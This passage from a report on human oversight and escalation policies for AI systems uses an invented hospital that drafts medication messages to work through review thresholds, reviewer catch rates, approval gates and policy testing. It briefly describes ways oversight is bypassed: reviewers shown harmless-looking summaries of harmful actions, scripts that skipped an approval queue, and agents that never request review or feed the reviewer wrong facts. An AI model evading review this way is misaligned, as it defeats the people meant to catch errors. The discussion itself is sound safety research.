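*p* × *d* × *L* > *k*, or equivalently *p* > *k* / (*d* × *L*)

Lonkar proves an equivalent rule, stated in terms of the chance that an error remains after review. If the reviewer catches every error, *d* is 1 and the rule reduces to Chow's. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper about content moderation, assumes a perfect reviewer when it weighs how serious a missed error is against the reviewer's time.

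Suppose a review costs 2, a wording error costs 10 and a dose error costs 2,000. These new figures are invented, and the units are arbitrary because only the ratios matter. The table gives the chance of error above which a review is worth its cost.

| Type of error | Loss | Threshold if *d* = 0.8 | Threshold if *d* = 0.136 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 10 | 25% | 147%, so review never pays |
| Dose | 2,000 | 0.125% | 0.74% |

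If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the hospital should tolerate a one-in-five chance of clumsy wording but not a one-in-500 chance of a wrong dose. Using the same confidence threshold for both would either waste reviews on wording or let dangerous doses through.

The 13.6% catch rate is an example of reviewers approving nearly everything. Reviewing for wording is not worthwhile at that rate, because it requires a catch rate of at least 20%. Reviewing doses is still worthwhile if the chance of error is above 0.74%, but reviewers would miss about 86% of the wrong doses, so the hospital could satisfy the cost rule and still have a dangerous system.

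The rule also leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. If *s* is the spoil rate and a spoiled draft costs as much as any other error, review pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *k* + (1 − *p*) × *s* × *L*

If pharmacists change one correct dose in 1,000 to a wrong one, the threshold for dose errors doubles to 0.25%. If they do so with 3% of correct doses, roughly the rate in the earlier example, the threshold rises to 3.7%. Reviewing very reliable messages can therefore do more harm than good. Having a second pharmacist confirm any change to a dose might help, because it would reduce mistaken changes without adding work when nobody changes the draft.

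The hospital could tell the model these costs and let it decide when to escalate, but models don't weigh them consistently. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, along with a stated accuracy for the prediction. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Two other models escalated so often that their estimates were above 100%.

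DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also told the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation, which makes 75% the right threshold. Qwen3.5-9B made the better choice 62% of the time without being told this, 64% when told, and 79% when it also reasoned at length before deciding. GPT-5-mini improved from 65% to 76% and then 87%. Further training on worked calculations brought Qwen3.5-9B close to 100%, but only when the prompt supplied the accuracy. Newer models may do better, but the hospital can avoid the problem by calculating the threshold in ordinary software.

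### Fixed rules, varying thresholds and single scores

The simplest way to account for content risk is a fixed rule. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that first blocks everything on a forbidden list, then allows everything on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. Google's built-in protections for children are also fixed, since customers can't adjust them. Such rules don't use the model's confidence, so an overconfident model can't bypass them. They do depend on recognising the content, so a rule about insulin fails if the software doesn't recognise a brand name. They can also be expensive, for example if a pharmacist has to review every message that contains a dose.

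Another approach is to vary the confidence threshold with the risk, as in the calculation for wording and dose errors. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) also treats confidence, risk and reversibility as separate inputs. In its scheme, an agent can proceed with a warning if the remaining uncertainty is acceptable and the action is reversible, but must pause for a person when the decision needs human judgement. A varying threshold needs fewer reviews than a fixed rule, but it only works if the estimated chance of error is accurate.

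A third option is to combine all the factors into a single score, as *AURA* (2025) does for the risks of an agent's action. This makes it easy to rank a queue. A common objection is that high confidence can cancel out high severity, so the most dangerous errors go unreviewed.

The objection is right about weighted averages. Suppose the hospital gives uncertainty a weight of 0.7 and severity a weight of 0.3, both scored from 0 to 1. A dose message with a 1% chance of error and the maximum severity scores 0.307. A message with a 50% chance of clumsy wording and a severity of 0.1 scores 0.38, so the pharmacist reads it first. But reviewing the dose would prevent an expected loss of 16 (0.01 × 0.8 × 2,000), compared with 4 for the wording. Changing the weights can't remove the problem, because Lonkar proves that under any weighted average of several measures, one system can score higher overall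 than another while doing worse on the measure that matters most.

The product *p* × *d* × *L* is also a single score, and it ranks these two messages correctly. It lets confidence outweigh severity, which is right if the confidence is accurate. A dose with a one-in-100,000 chance of being wrong isn't worth a review. But the estimate of *p* may be wrong. If the system puts the chance of error at 0.01% when it is really 1%, the expected benefit of a review appears to be 0.16 instead of 16, and nobody reads the message. The hospital is probably much more certain that a dose error is serious than that the chance of one is below 0.1%.

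Single scores can have less obvious faults too. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes GuardedAct, a system that repairs server failures and requires human review when an action's "rollback confidence" is too low. The formula is

rollback confidence = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

where *B* is how much the action could affect, *B*max is the largest *B* among the actions under consideration in that incident, and *r* is how easily someone could undo the action. Restarting a service has an *r* of 0.10. Suppose a restart would affect 100 users. If that is the largest effect under consideration, it scores 0.10. If another option would affect 10,000 users, the same restart scores 0.991 and could go ahead without review. The restart is no safer in the second case, so a fixed maximum would be better.

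In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) score each answer by multiplying the chance of error by its impact and by how easily a reviewer could fix it, then dividing by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with capacity to review 144. Ranking by this score selected about 102 errors that could be fixed with the available evidence, compared with 43 when ranking by risk alone, but the errors left unreviewed were more severe overall. The researchers rated a wrong conclusion as having three times the impact of a wrong number but only a fifth of the ease of repair, so at equal risk the wrong number ranked first.

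Park and colleagues set these ratings themselves rather than measuring them with human reviewers. They also gave credit only for repairing an answer. A pharmacist who can't repair a dangerous draft can still block it, so the hospital should count blocked drafts when it estimates *d*.

It makes sense to combine the three methods. The hospital could use fixed rules for dangerous content whose error rate it hasn't established, risk-dependent thresholds for everything else, and the product *p* × *d* × *L* to order the queue when pharmacists can't read every draft above its threshold.

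### How much evidence a low threshold needs

To stop reviewing a group of dose messages, the hospital would need good evidence that fewer than 0.125% of them are wrong. Finding no errors in the first 100 would show very little. If the true error rate were exactly 0.125%, the chance of finding none in *n* independent cases would be (1 − 0.00125)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, this chance must be at most 5%, which gives

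*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99875 ≈ 2,396

So the hospital would have to check about 2,400 messages without finding an error, which would take all of the pharmacists' review time for ten days. If they found one error, they would need to check about 3,800 messages in total to support the same claim.

The hospital might need a larger sample. If the checkers catch only 80% of errors, it needs about 3,000 messages in which they find no error. Lonkar also proposes a separate limit for each critical kind of mistake, so that a good average can't offset a failure on any one of them. With five such limits, the hospital could test each at 99% confidence to keep 95% confidence in all of them together, which would take about 3,700 cases per test.

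The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If 2,400 messages come from only 12 templates, they may provide little more evidence than a few dozen. The result applies only to the kind of message and system version the hospital tested.

### Limits on rare, severe losses

The cost rule minimises the average loss, so it does not distinguish steady losses from rare disasters when the averages are equal. Suppose the hospital is choosing between two review policies. The first loses 1,000 every day. The second loses 500 on 990 days out of 1,000 and 50,500 on the other ten. Both lose 1,000 a day on average, but the hospital may have good reason to avoid the second, since some of its losses would be deaths.

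Chatrath and colleagues allow for this by adding an optional limit to their search for the cheapest review policy. One version caps the probability of a specified severe event. Another caps the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss across the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5% of days. In the example, that average is 1,000 for the first policy and 10,500 for the second, so a cap of 5,000 would rule out the second.

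Such a limit is only as good as the estimates behind it. About one day in 100 is bad in this example, so a three-month trial could easily include no bad days. The hospital might do better to cap how much can go wrong, for example by limiting how many messages a template change can affect before someone checks the first few.

### Delay, and harms without a price

Review also delays the message, so the cost of waiting must be added to the cost of the review. Suppose a message tells a patient to stop taking a recalled drug tonight, and the expected cost of holding it for two hours is 30. The threshold for reviewing it rises from 0.125% to 2%. Ghanem compares the time available for the decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the time available is shorter, the organisation has to choose between letting the system act without approval and not automating the action. The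 hospital may also have a safer temporary option, such as telling the patient not to take another tablet until a pharmacist rings.

The loss is harder to quantify when the harm is a stroke, a breach of privacy or unfair treatment. Lonkar recommends using money only where evidence supports the estimate, and otherwise reporting how often errors occur in each severity class. But severity scores can't replace losses in the formula. The hospital's dose error costs 200 times as much as its wording error. If someone scored them 10 and 1 on an impact scale and multiplied by those scores, the dose error would count only ten times as much. With the wording threshold still at 25%, the dose threshold would be 2.5% instead of 0.125%.

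The hospital can often avoid putting an exact price on an error by calculating how many reviews it takes to catch one, which is 1 / (*p* × *d*). If 0.1% of messages are wrong and pharmacists catch 80% of the errors, they read 1,250 messages for each error they catch. At two minutes a message, that takes about 42 hours. A committee may find it easier to decide whether preventing one stroke is worth 42 hours than to agree on a price for a stroke. The committee should include patients, because the hospital pays for the reviews but patients suffer most of the harm from errors.

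### When one incident leads to another

The calculation so far has treated each case separately, but in a long task an agent's early mistake, such as opening the wrong patient's record, can lead to later ones.

Yan and colleagues model this with a Hawkes process, a mathematical description of events that make further events more likely. In a simplified form, the rate of incidents at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ *a* × e^(−β(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

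Here μ is the background rate, and the sum covers all past incidents, where *t*ᵢ is the time of incident *i*. Each incident immediately raises the rate by *a*, and this increase then fades at a speed set by β.

Suppose the background rate is 0.1 incidents an hour, and each incident adds 0.3 an hour, an effect that halves every hour. After three incidents in quick succession, the rate is 1.0 an hour, ten times the background rate. If there are no more incidents for three hours, it falls to about 0.21. Each incident directly causes an average of 0.43 others, or 0.76 including the further incidents that those cause. If all incidents cost about the same, preventing one saves an average of 1.76 times its own cost, so the hospital should use a higher *L* and review more.

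There is some evidence that past incidents help predict later ones. Yan and colleagues compared models with and without incident history on two sets of agent records, one with 163 coding sessions, of which they kept 78 for testing, and one with 9,017 decisions from 950 runs. History improved the predictions in both. They call this analysis exploratory, and the error labels for the coding sessions are provisional. The result also doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because an unusually difficult task could produce a cluster of errors by itself.

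They then used the model to study when a person should take control. In their simulation, work is either directed by a person with AI assistance or left to an autonomous agent. A learning algorithm decides how much the person checks and how urgently to switch between the two modes. It weighs the quality of the work against the human time required, the instability that incidents cause, and a penalty for each handover. Two projects of equal quality can need different decisions if one has just had a run of incidents. The person may need to keep control after the visible damage is repaired, until enough time has passed without another incident.

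The best share of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. When the system started in autonomous operation, a person was in control 0.9% of the time if incidents had half the baseline tendency to trigger others, 46.4% at the baseline, and 73.6% at one and a half times the baseline. Raising the fixed cost of human time from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline cut the human share from 76.0% to 13.7%. A higher charge for handovers made whoever started in control more likely to stay in control. An organisation would therefore need to measure how strongly its own incidents tend to trigger others before using such a policy.

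These results come from a simulated environment that assumes human checking weakens the spread of incidents and that the supervisor learns of each incident promptly. In the hospital, a wrong dose may be discovered only after a week, so the record could show few incidents while errors are spreading. Because the model controls how likely a handover is at each moment, it can't guarantee an immediate one. Yan and colleagues note that critical incidents may need a separate override that works at once.

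## How is an escalation policy written down?

When a threshold makes the hospital's software hold a draft, an escalation policy sets out in writing who should read it, how soon, and what happens if nobody does. Without a policy, staff have to work this out as they go. In the diaries and interviews that Suksakul and colleagues analysed, people negotiated who could decide based on expertise, context and confidence in the output, often going beyond their formal roles. An experienced team may manage well this way, but a pharmacist on her first night shift needs to know whether she is allowed to block a message.

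### What a complete policy contains

A complete policy has ten fields: the trigger, the order in which rules apply, the reviewer's role, the information she sees, the decisions she may make, her deadline, the default if nobody answers, the second level of review, the record, and the policy's version and owner.

The order of the rules matters because one draft can match several of them. A message about insulin for a patient with no recent kidney test might match one rule that sends messages about doses to a ward pharmacist and another that sends cases with missing tests to a specialist. If the policy doesn't specify which rule takes priority, the programmer will make that clinical decision, perhaps without noticing.

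Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, says a request for review should state what is at stake, the evidence, the options, a recommended action, why the software can't decide by itself, what is on hold, and what will restart it. A recommendation can sway the reviewer, so for consequential decisions Jarmak suggests asking for their judgement before showing the recommendation. The reviewer should also see the original material. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks in which reviewers receive a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

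The permitted decisions should include more than approval and rejection. In 31% of the 95 failed agent runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, something flagged a deviation, but no response removed the error. The study included only failed runs, so it could not count runs that a good response had rescued. Still, in 56 of the 95 runs, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have repeated if restored to an earlier state. Similarly, if a pharmacist rejects a draft because the record contains the wrong weight, the system will probably write the same wrong dose again unless she can correct the record.

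A policy needs to state what counts as meeting a deadline. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) separates the time a person takes to acknowledge a handover from the time they take to gain competent control. A pharmacist might open a draft within a minute but need another ten to find the patient's results. If opening the draft were enough to meet the deadline, the draft would count as on time even if she never reached a decision.

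If drafts were sent when no pharmacist had responded, a pharmacist could still stop a message, but approval would no longer be required. Holding drafts indefinitely can also be unsafe, because a patient may be at home with a new medicine and no instructions. The hospital could instead send a fixed text that a pharmacist has approved in advance.

### A policy for the hospital

The hospital's software checks each draft against the rules below, from top to bottom, and applies the first one that matches. The policy and its numbers are invented.

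| Rule | Trigger | Action or reviewer | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | The draft states a dose that differs from the prescription | Senior pharmacist | 1 hour |
| Missing test | The draft states a dose of a drug that needs a kidney test, and the record has no recent result | Specialist pharmacist | 1 hour |
| Stated dose | The draft states any other dose | Ward pharmacist | 2 hours |
| Weak draft | The draft states no dose, and its confidence is below 0.75 | The system sends the drug's standard leaflet instead | None |
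| Routine | Anything else | The system sends the draft | None |

The remaining fields are the same for every draft that waits for a person.

| Field | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Information shown | The prescription, the latest tests, the patient's other medicines, the draft, and the rule that held it. Under "mismatch" and "missing test", the draft appears only after the pharmacist enters the dose she expects. |
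| Permitted decisions | Release, edit or block the draft; correct the record and have the system draft again; pass the case to a specialist |
| Second level | When a deadline passes, the draft moves to the on-call pharmacist, who has one more hour |
| Default if nobody answers | The draft stays on hold, and the patient receives a fixed text with the number of a staffed phone line |
| Record | The rule, the policy version, the draft before and after, the decision and reason, and when the pharmacist opened and decided the case |
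| Version and owner | Version 1.0; the chief pharmacist, who alone can change a rule |

Suppose the system drafts a message about a blood thinner. The dose matches the prescription, the kidney test is recent, and the system's confidence is 0.99. The "stated dose" rule still holds the message, because that rule doesn't use confidence. A ward pharmacist reads the message 40 minutes later and releases it.

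The next draft is about insulin for a patient whose record has no kidney test. It matches both "missing test" and "stated dose", and goes to a specialist because "missing test" comes first in the table. The specialist is in a clinic, so after an hour the draft moves to the on-call pharmacist, who finds the result in the laboratory's own system, adds it to the record and asks for a new draft. The new draft starts again at the top of the table, because a correction could otherwise introduce an error that nobody checks. It now matches only "stated dose", so a ward pharmacist reviews it.

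The third message tells a man to stop taking a recalled tablet, starting tonight. It states no dose, and the system's confidence in it is only 0.6 because it rarely writes such messages. The "weak draft" rule therefore replaces the message with the standard leaflet, which tells him to take one tablet every morning. Each rule looks sensible by itself, but together they replace a correct warning with a dangerous instruction that no pharmacist sees.

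The chief pharmacist fixes this by adding a rule at the top of the table for any draft that tells a patient to stop or pause a medicine. The on-call pharmacist gets 15 minutes to review it. If she doesn't answer, the patient receives a fixed text asking him not to take another tablet until a pharmacist rings. The revised table becomes version 1.1, and the version number in each record later shows which messages went out under the faulty rules.

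### Oversight as a separate component

Cheng and Cheng argue against building rules like these into the program that uses them, such as the one that drafts the hospital's messages. They observe that teams usually write approval steps into each application, which leaves an organisation with duplicate rules, inconsistent behaviour and scattered records of what people decided. They propose one separate component that handles human review for every agent. They compare this to earlier changes in business software, when databases took over data storage in the 1970s and separate programs took over workflow management in the 1980s.

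Four dimensions describe each intervention in their design:

- When: the conditions that call for a person, such as a large financial effect, low confidence or an unfamiliar case.
- Who: the role responsible, which the component matches to a particular person at the time.
- What: the kind of involvement, such as approving an action, adding context or only monitoring.
- Where: the channel, such as a messaging app, email or a dashboard.

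The last of these is easy to forget, but a one-hour deadline is little use if the request goes to an inbox that the specialist doesn't read until the end of her clinic. The four dimensions don't cover the order of rules, the deadline or the default, so the hospital would have to add these.

An agent uses the component's request interface to send the proposed action, the relevant facts and a "rubric", which sets out the criteria for approval by a person or by the system. If the case doesn't need a person, the component can return an automatic decision. Otherwise, it finds the reviewer and sends her the case. The agent then checks the decision interface at intervals for an answer, or it can give the component an address to send the answer to, which avoids repeated checks but requires the agent to be reachable over the network. The answer states whether a person or an automated process made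 the decision, so the hospital could tell patients truthfully which messages a pharmacist had reviewed.

A shared component would be useful if the hospital also had agents that wrote discharge letters and booked blood tests. The chief pharmacist could change a rule about insulin once, and the change would apply to every agent. However, a mistake in the rule or a failure of the component would also affect all of them. Rules inside each application can use details that a general component lacks, such as which template produced a draft. A reasonable compromise would be to share the roles, deadlines and records, and let each department manage its own triggers.

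Separating the component doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it. In Cheng and Cheng's design, the agent starts the request and may supply the facts itself. If the agent misreads the drug's name, the component could approve the message automatically. The component can also fetch facts from the organisation's own systems, which is safer. If the agent never sends a request, no review takes place, so the hospital should have its messaging service refuse any message without a valid release from the component.

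Jarmak built such a gate, an approval queue for decisions her agents were not allowed to make, but an audit later found ways around it. Some scripts continued when a required component was missing, and some commands ran without the validation the queue was supposed to enforce.

Cheng and Cheng present a design and report no evaluation. Their argument for consistency is plausible, but they don't measure whether a shared component catches more errors, causes fewer delays or costs less than rules inside each application.

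### Approval and pausing in agent software

Many agent products already pause for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found such a mechanism in 15 production systems, and the *Singapore Consensus* describes the options in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper on automated laboratories, describes another in the Osprey framework. These mechanisms differ mainly in what they show the person.

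| Software | What the person decides |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Cursor, Windsurf, Manus | By default, whether each command may run |
| Claude Code, when editing files | Whether to accept the changes, which it displays against the existing text |
| Devin | Whether to accept the plan, and later the finished code |
| Bedrock Agents, "user confirmation" | Whether a proposed action goes ahead |
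| Bedrock Agents, "return of control" | What the action's details should be, and what context to add before it runs |
| Osprey | Whether to accept a plan before laboratory equipment runs it |

Some products offer options besides allowing or denying an action. Administrators of Cursor can also attach a warning or require an extra step. Asking a reviewer about every command soon produces a lot of requests, and the *Singapore Consensus* reports that Microsoft has argued for sending reviewers only actions that are uncertain or have a higher impact.

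An approval prompt covers only part of an escalation policy. A programmer who runs a coding agent is often at her keyboard, so the agent can wait for her. The hospital's system has to find whoever is on duty, and it needs a deadline and a default because a patient is waiting. Cheng and Cheng suggest carrying some of this information in the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents. For example, the conditions for review could travel with the request, and the reviewer's role could come from identity data. They don't report testing this.

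*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 68% of deployed agents run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. The study surveyed 306 people who build agents and kept 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Only 60 of these answered the question about steps, so the 68% represents about 41 systems. In 47% of the 60, the limit was four steps or fewer.

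The question was how many steps could run "until user input is required". A user could be another piece of software, although only about 8% of the systems mainly served software. The input could also be an answer to a question or a new request rather than a review. The result therefore shows that most of these systems worked in short stretches, but it doesn't show that a reviewer checked their work every ten steps. Even a random sample of 60 answers would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, and Pan and colleagues recruited largely through events and professional networks. They present their findings as evidence of how developers approach the problem in 2025, rather than as fixed rates.

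Their 20 interviews are more helpful for writing a policy. Every team that used an AI reviewer also used human reviewers. The AI reviewer scored its confidence in each answer, and the teams sent experts the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. One of these systems helps clinicians get approval from insurers. Fifteen of the 20 systems didn't have to respond immediately, so they could more easily wait for a reviewer.

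### When more drafts qualify than people can review

All 300 of the hospital's daily dose messages match a rule that requires a pharmacist, but the pharmacists have time for only 240, so the backlog grows by 60 a day. After ten days it contains 600 drafts. If pharmacists work in order of arrival, a new draft then waits two and a half days, well past the two-hour deadline.

Jarmak recommends converting a check's error rates into an expected number of cases before using the check. A small change in a rate can fill a review queue. If an automatic check's false-alarm rate rose from 21% to 27%, reviewers would have to look at 57 more of the hospital's 950 sound drafts each day.

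To compare the options, suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 of the 50 daily errors are in dose messages, that each causes a loss of 2,000 units, and that pharmacists catch 80% of the errors they see. The loss avoided by a review is the chance of error × 0.8 × 2,000.

| Kind of dose message | Messages a day | Chance of error | Loss avoided per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk drug, new dose | 60 | 25% | 400 |
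| Other drug, new dose | 120 | 10% | 160 |
| Repeat prescription, same dose | 120 | 2.5% | 40 |

A review costs 2 units, so all 300 are worth reviewing. The hospital must either find more time or decide which reviews to skip. The next table uses an assumed cost of 10 units for each day a message is delayed.

| Option | Extra cost or loss per day |
|---|---|
| Release a random 60 drafts without review | 9,600 |
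| Raise the threshold so that repeat prescriptions no longer qualify | 4,800 |
| Rank drafts by loss avoided and release the lowest 60 | 2,400 |
| Hold the lowest 60 | 600 on the first day, rising by 600 every day |
| Pay for two more hours of pharmacists' time | 120 |

Raising the threshold is simple and easy to explain, but here it removes 120 drafts when the hospital needs to remove only 60. More precise estimates of the chance of error would let the hospital get closer to 60. Even then, a fixed threshold that suits an average day would select too many drafts on a busy day and leave pharmacists idle on a quiet one.

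Ranking uses every review place, but whether a patient's message gets reviewed depends on what else arrives that day. The hospital should therefore list the types of draft it will never release without review, such as those about high-risk drugs. The ranking also depends on the estimates. If errors in repeat prescriptions were really as common as in other new doses, releasing 60 of them would lose 9,600 instead of 2,400.

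Holding drafts works for a short peak followed by a quieter period. With a permanent shortage, it is worse than releasing the same drafts from the fifth day onwards. Ranking drafts as well as holding them can also leave the least urgent drafts waiting forever, because more urgent ones keep arriving. A maximum wait, after which the fixed text is used, would prevent this.

On these numbers, the hospital should pay for two more hours of pharmacist time, enough for 60 reviews at two minutes each, plus some spare capacity. If the number of qualifying drafts averaged exactly 240 but varied from day to day, the pharmacists would still fall behind on busy days, because they couldn't save unused time from quiet ones.

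Reviewing the 240 highest-ranked drafts at an 80% catch rate stops 22.8 errors a day. If the same pharmacists read all 300 drafts in the same eight hours, they would have 96 seconds for each instead of 120. They would stop more errors only if their catch rate stayed above 76%, so a small loss of attention would cancel the benefit. Ghanem argues that organisations should cope with growing volume by letting the system do more alone, not by making each approval more superficial, and that they should record who authorised each such change. In the hospital, this would make the chief pharmacist responsible for releasing the 60 lowest-ranked drafts without review, rather than a pharmacist who skimmed them.

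### Revising the thresholds

The policy's owner should review its thresholds on set dates and whenever the system or its workload changes. Jarmak recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged cases, separately for each level of risk and each version of the check. Jerry and colleagues also propose that supervisors compare escalation rates between groups of patients, and between single-drug and multi-drug instructions. A steady overall rate could hide a sharp rise among patients with low vision.

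The right response to a change in the numbers depends on its cause. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, distinguish three causes: the system has got worse, the experts have changed how they work, or the standard for judging outputs has changed. Suppose pharmacists suddenly correct twice as many insulin messages. If a model update caused the increase, the hospital should restore the earlier model and review more messages. If a new guideline caused it, someone should update the material the system uses. If the increase is only because pharmacists have started correcting punctuation, the hospital should record those corrections separately and leave the threshold alone.

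It makes sense for the hospital to tighten a policy faster than it relaxes it. In *Safe-SDL*, a laboratory system gains autonomy after operating without incidents, typically for hundreds of operations. It loses autonomy automatically after an incident, and regains it only after people have found the cause and verified a correction. But hundreds of operations may be too few. If 300 independent operations produce no incident, the laboratory can be 95% confident only that the incident rate is below about 1%. That could be enough for minor wording errors, but the hospital's threshold for dose errors was 0.125%. The record also has to include incidents discovered late, such as a wrong dose that a ward notices a week afterwards.

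### Relaxing review after repeated approvals

Cheng and Cheng's suggestion that repeated approvals may justify automation has become common. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) likewise recommends reducing human intervention as agents behave consistently and predictably.

Weber and Taneja turn this idea into an exact rule. For each skill, they calculate the correction rate, the share of outputs that a person had to correct. The system gains autonomy in that skill only if the rate is below a set limit and lower than it was three measurement periods earlier. If the organisation has a validated automatic quality score, enough outputs must also pass it, and a person must authorise the change. The system loses autonomy automatically if the correction rate rises too high or cases become too unfamiliar.

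The difficulty is that a correction rate measures the reviewers as well as the system. If reviewers change only faulty drafts, then

correction rate = error rate × catch rate

Suppose 10% of the hospital's drafts are wrong throughout the year, but the share of errors the pharmacists catch falls from 80% to 20%. The correction rate then falls from 8% to 2%, so the system appears to have improved fourfold when only the checking has got worse. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can come from a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully, and they recommend periodically testing reviewers with planted errors. Their rule depends heavily on these tests, because a gradual loss of attention produces the same fall in corrections that the rule requires. The loss of attention would also keep the correction rate too low to trigger the automatic withdrawal of autonomy.

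Both authors work for the company Pheo. Their small pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, with a model judging the quality of the answers, and it didn't test whether the rule promotes the right skills.

A long run of approvals can be strong or weak evidence, depending on the catch rate. Suppose the hospital wants to stop reviewing repeat prescriptions, 2.5% of which are actually wrong, and pharmacists approve 300 in a row. If *d* is the catch rate, the chance of this happening is

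(1 − 0.025 × *d*)³⁰⁰

If 2.5% of drafts contain errors and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, the chance of 300 straight approvals is about 0.2%, so such a run would be good evidence that the error rate is lower than 2.5%. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of errors, the chance is 36%, so the run would be little evidence about the quality of the drafts. If they catch none, the chance is 100%.

The hospital should therefore measure how often reviewers catch wrong proposals over the same period in which it counts approvals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends planting wrong proposals to test this ("habituation testing"), and recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. If reviewers approve proposals without really checking them, the system already has more autonomy than the policy states, and relaxing the policy would only make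 this official.

Jarmak counts proposals that reviewers approve unchanged separately from those they correct first. If a reviewer corrected the date range in every database query before approving it, the approval rate would be 100% even though the system was wrong every time. Jarmak also keeps separate records for different actions, since hundreds of successful service restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely change passwords. She cites an article that proposes widening autonomy once about 95% of approvals need no changes, but notes that it reports no measurements to support that figure. For repeat prescriptions, 5% of drafts needing a change could be far too many if the changes were to doses.

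Once the hospital stops reviewing a kind of message, it stops receiving corrections for it, so it needs regular audits of a random sample. Ghanem argues that careful audits within well-defined limits catch more errors than approving every action at high volume, because people who approve constantly become complacent. He bases this on earlier research into complacency, not on a direct comparison of the two. His claim can't be true in every case, since auditing 10% of messages and catching 90% of their errors stops 9% of all errors, while reviewing every message and catching only 13.6% of errors stops more. The main advantage of an audit is a much better estimate of how often the system is wrong.

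Ghanem also points out that people lose skill when they stop doing routine work, and that organisations should schedule practice to prevent this. If pharmacists stopped reading repeat prescriptions altogether, they would be less familiar with normal ones when an unusual case reached them. The hospital could mix the audit sample into their ordinary queue, so that the same reviews would measure the error rate and give the pharmacists some practice.

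## How can an escalation policy be tested before it is relied on?

Version 1.0 of the hospital's policy replaced a warning about a recalled tablet with an instruction to take it. The chief pharmacist could have found this fault before launch by writing a few dozen test drafts, deciding where each should go, and running them through the rules. Microsoft describes a similar test in its guidance for teams that build AI agents. It suggests a pass rate of 90–95% for escalation and blocking release below 85%, but tells teams to set these thresholds according to their own risks. The hospital would also have to check which tests failed, because the recalled tablet could be among the failures even at a 95% pass rate.

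Such tests show whether each draft goes to the right place, but not how many messages will be correct after review. That number depends on the system, the threshold and the pharmacists together.

### Choosing a policy and testing it on new cases

READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) is a procedure for measuring this. Chatrath and colleagues at the company Scale AI published it in September 2026. It has five steps:

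1. Define success. The organisation states what counts as a correct result, what share of cases must reach it, which kinds of policy it would consider, and what a review costs.
2. Run the agent on representative cases. The organisation saves each result, the agent's confidence in it, and whether it was right.
3. Choose a policy on one part of the cases. Of the policies that reach the target, it takes the cheapest. If every review costs the same, that is the one with the fewest reviews.
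4. Freeze the policy, including its threshold.
5. Test it on the remaining cases, which played no part in the choice.

When a reviewer sees only finished work, the reliability of the whole system is

R = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

Here *c* is autonomous coverage, *a* is the share of accepted cases that are right, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that are right after review. Moving the threshold changes *c* and *a* together, along the risk-coverage curve.

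In the invented hospital, 760 of the 1,000 messages go out without review and 740 of them are right, so *a* is 97.4%. If 228 of the 240 reviewed messages end up right, *h* is 95% and the system reaches 96.8%. If only 204 do, *h* is 85% and the system reaches 94.4%, which is worse than the 95% it would reach with no reviewers, because 950 of the 1,000 drafts were right.

Review breaks even when

740 + 240 × *h* = 950, so *h* = 210 / 240 = 87.5%

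The 210 is the number of reviewed drafts that were already right, so review helps only if *h* is higher than the system's accuracy on the same cases. With the hospital's earlier risk-coverage figures, the break-even value of *h* rises from 70% when pharmacists read only the 40 least certain drafts to 91.6% when they read 500, because the extra drafts are less often faulty.

The success rate of review can also change with the threshold. A stricter policy may send reviewers only the hardest cases, so the hospital can't assume that an *h* measured under one policy will hold under another.

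### Why an estimate above the target is not enough

Suppose the hospital wants 96% of messages to be right, and 968 of 1,000 test messages are. Another 1,000 messages would probably give a slightly different number, so the hospital needs to know how low the true rate could plausibly be. It can use a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound, which here is about 95.7%. If the true rate were any lower, a result of 968 or more would occur less than 5% of the time. The test therefore supports a target of 95.5%, but not 96%.

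The bound depends heavily on the number of cases. If the hospital had tested only 250 messages and 242 were right, the estimate would still be 96.8%, but the bound would fall to about 94.3%, and the hospital could not have ruled out that review was making things worse.

If the hospital tries 30 thresholds on the same messages and picks the one that reaches the target with the least review, its score is probably partly due to luck. Testing that threshold on cases that weren't used to choose it removes this advantage. If it fails, the hospital can't adjust it and test it again on the same cases, because those cases would then have influenced the choice.

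Chatrath and colleagues also aim five percentage points above the target when they choose a threshold. They tried 31 targets on 16 systems, which gave 496 policies. With the margin, 95% of these passed the final test, compared with 46% without it. Some margin would be necessary even if luck played no part in choosing the threshold, because a policy whose true reliability equals the target should pass at most 5% of the time.

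### Sixteen systems on 750 clinical audits

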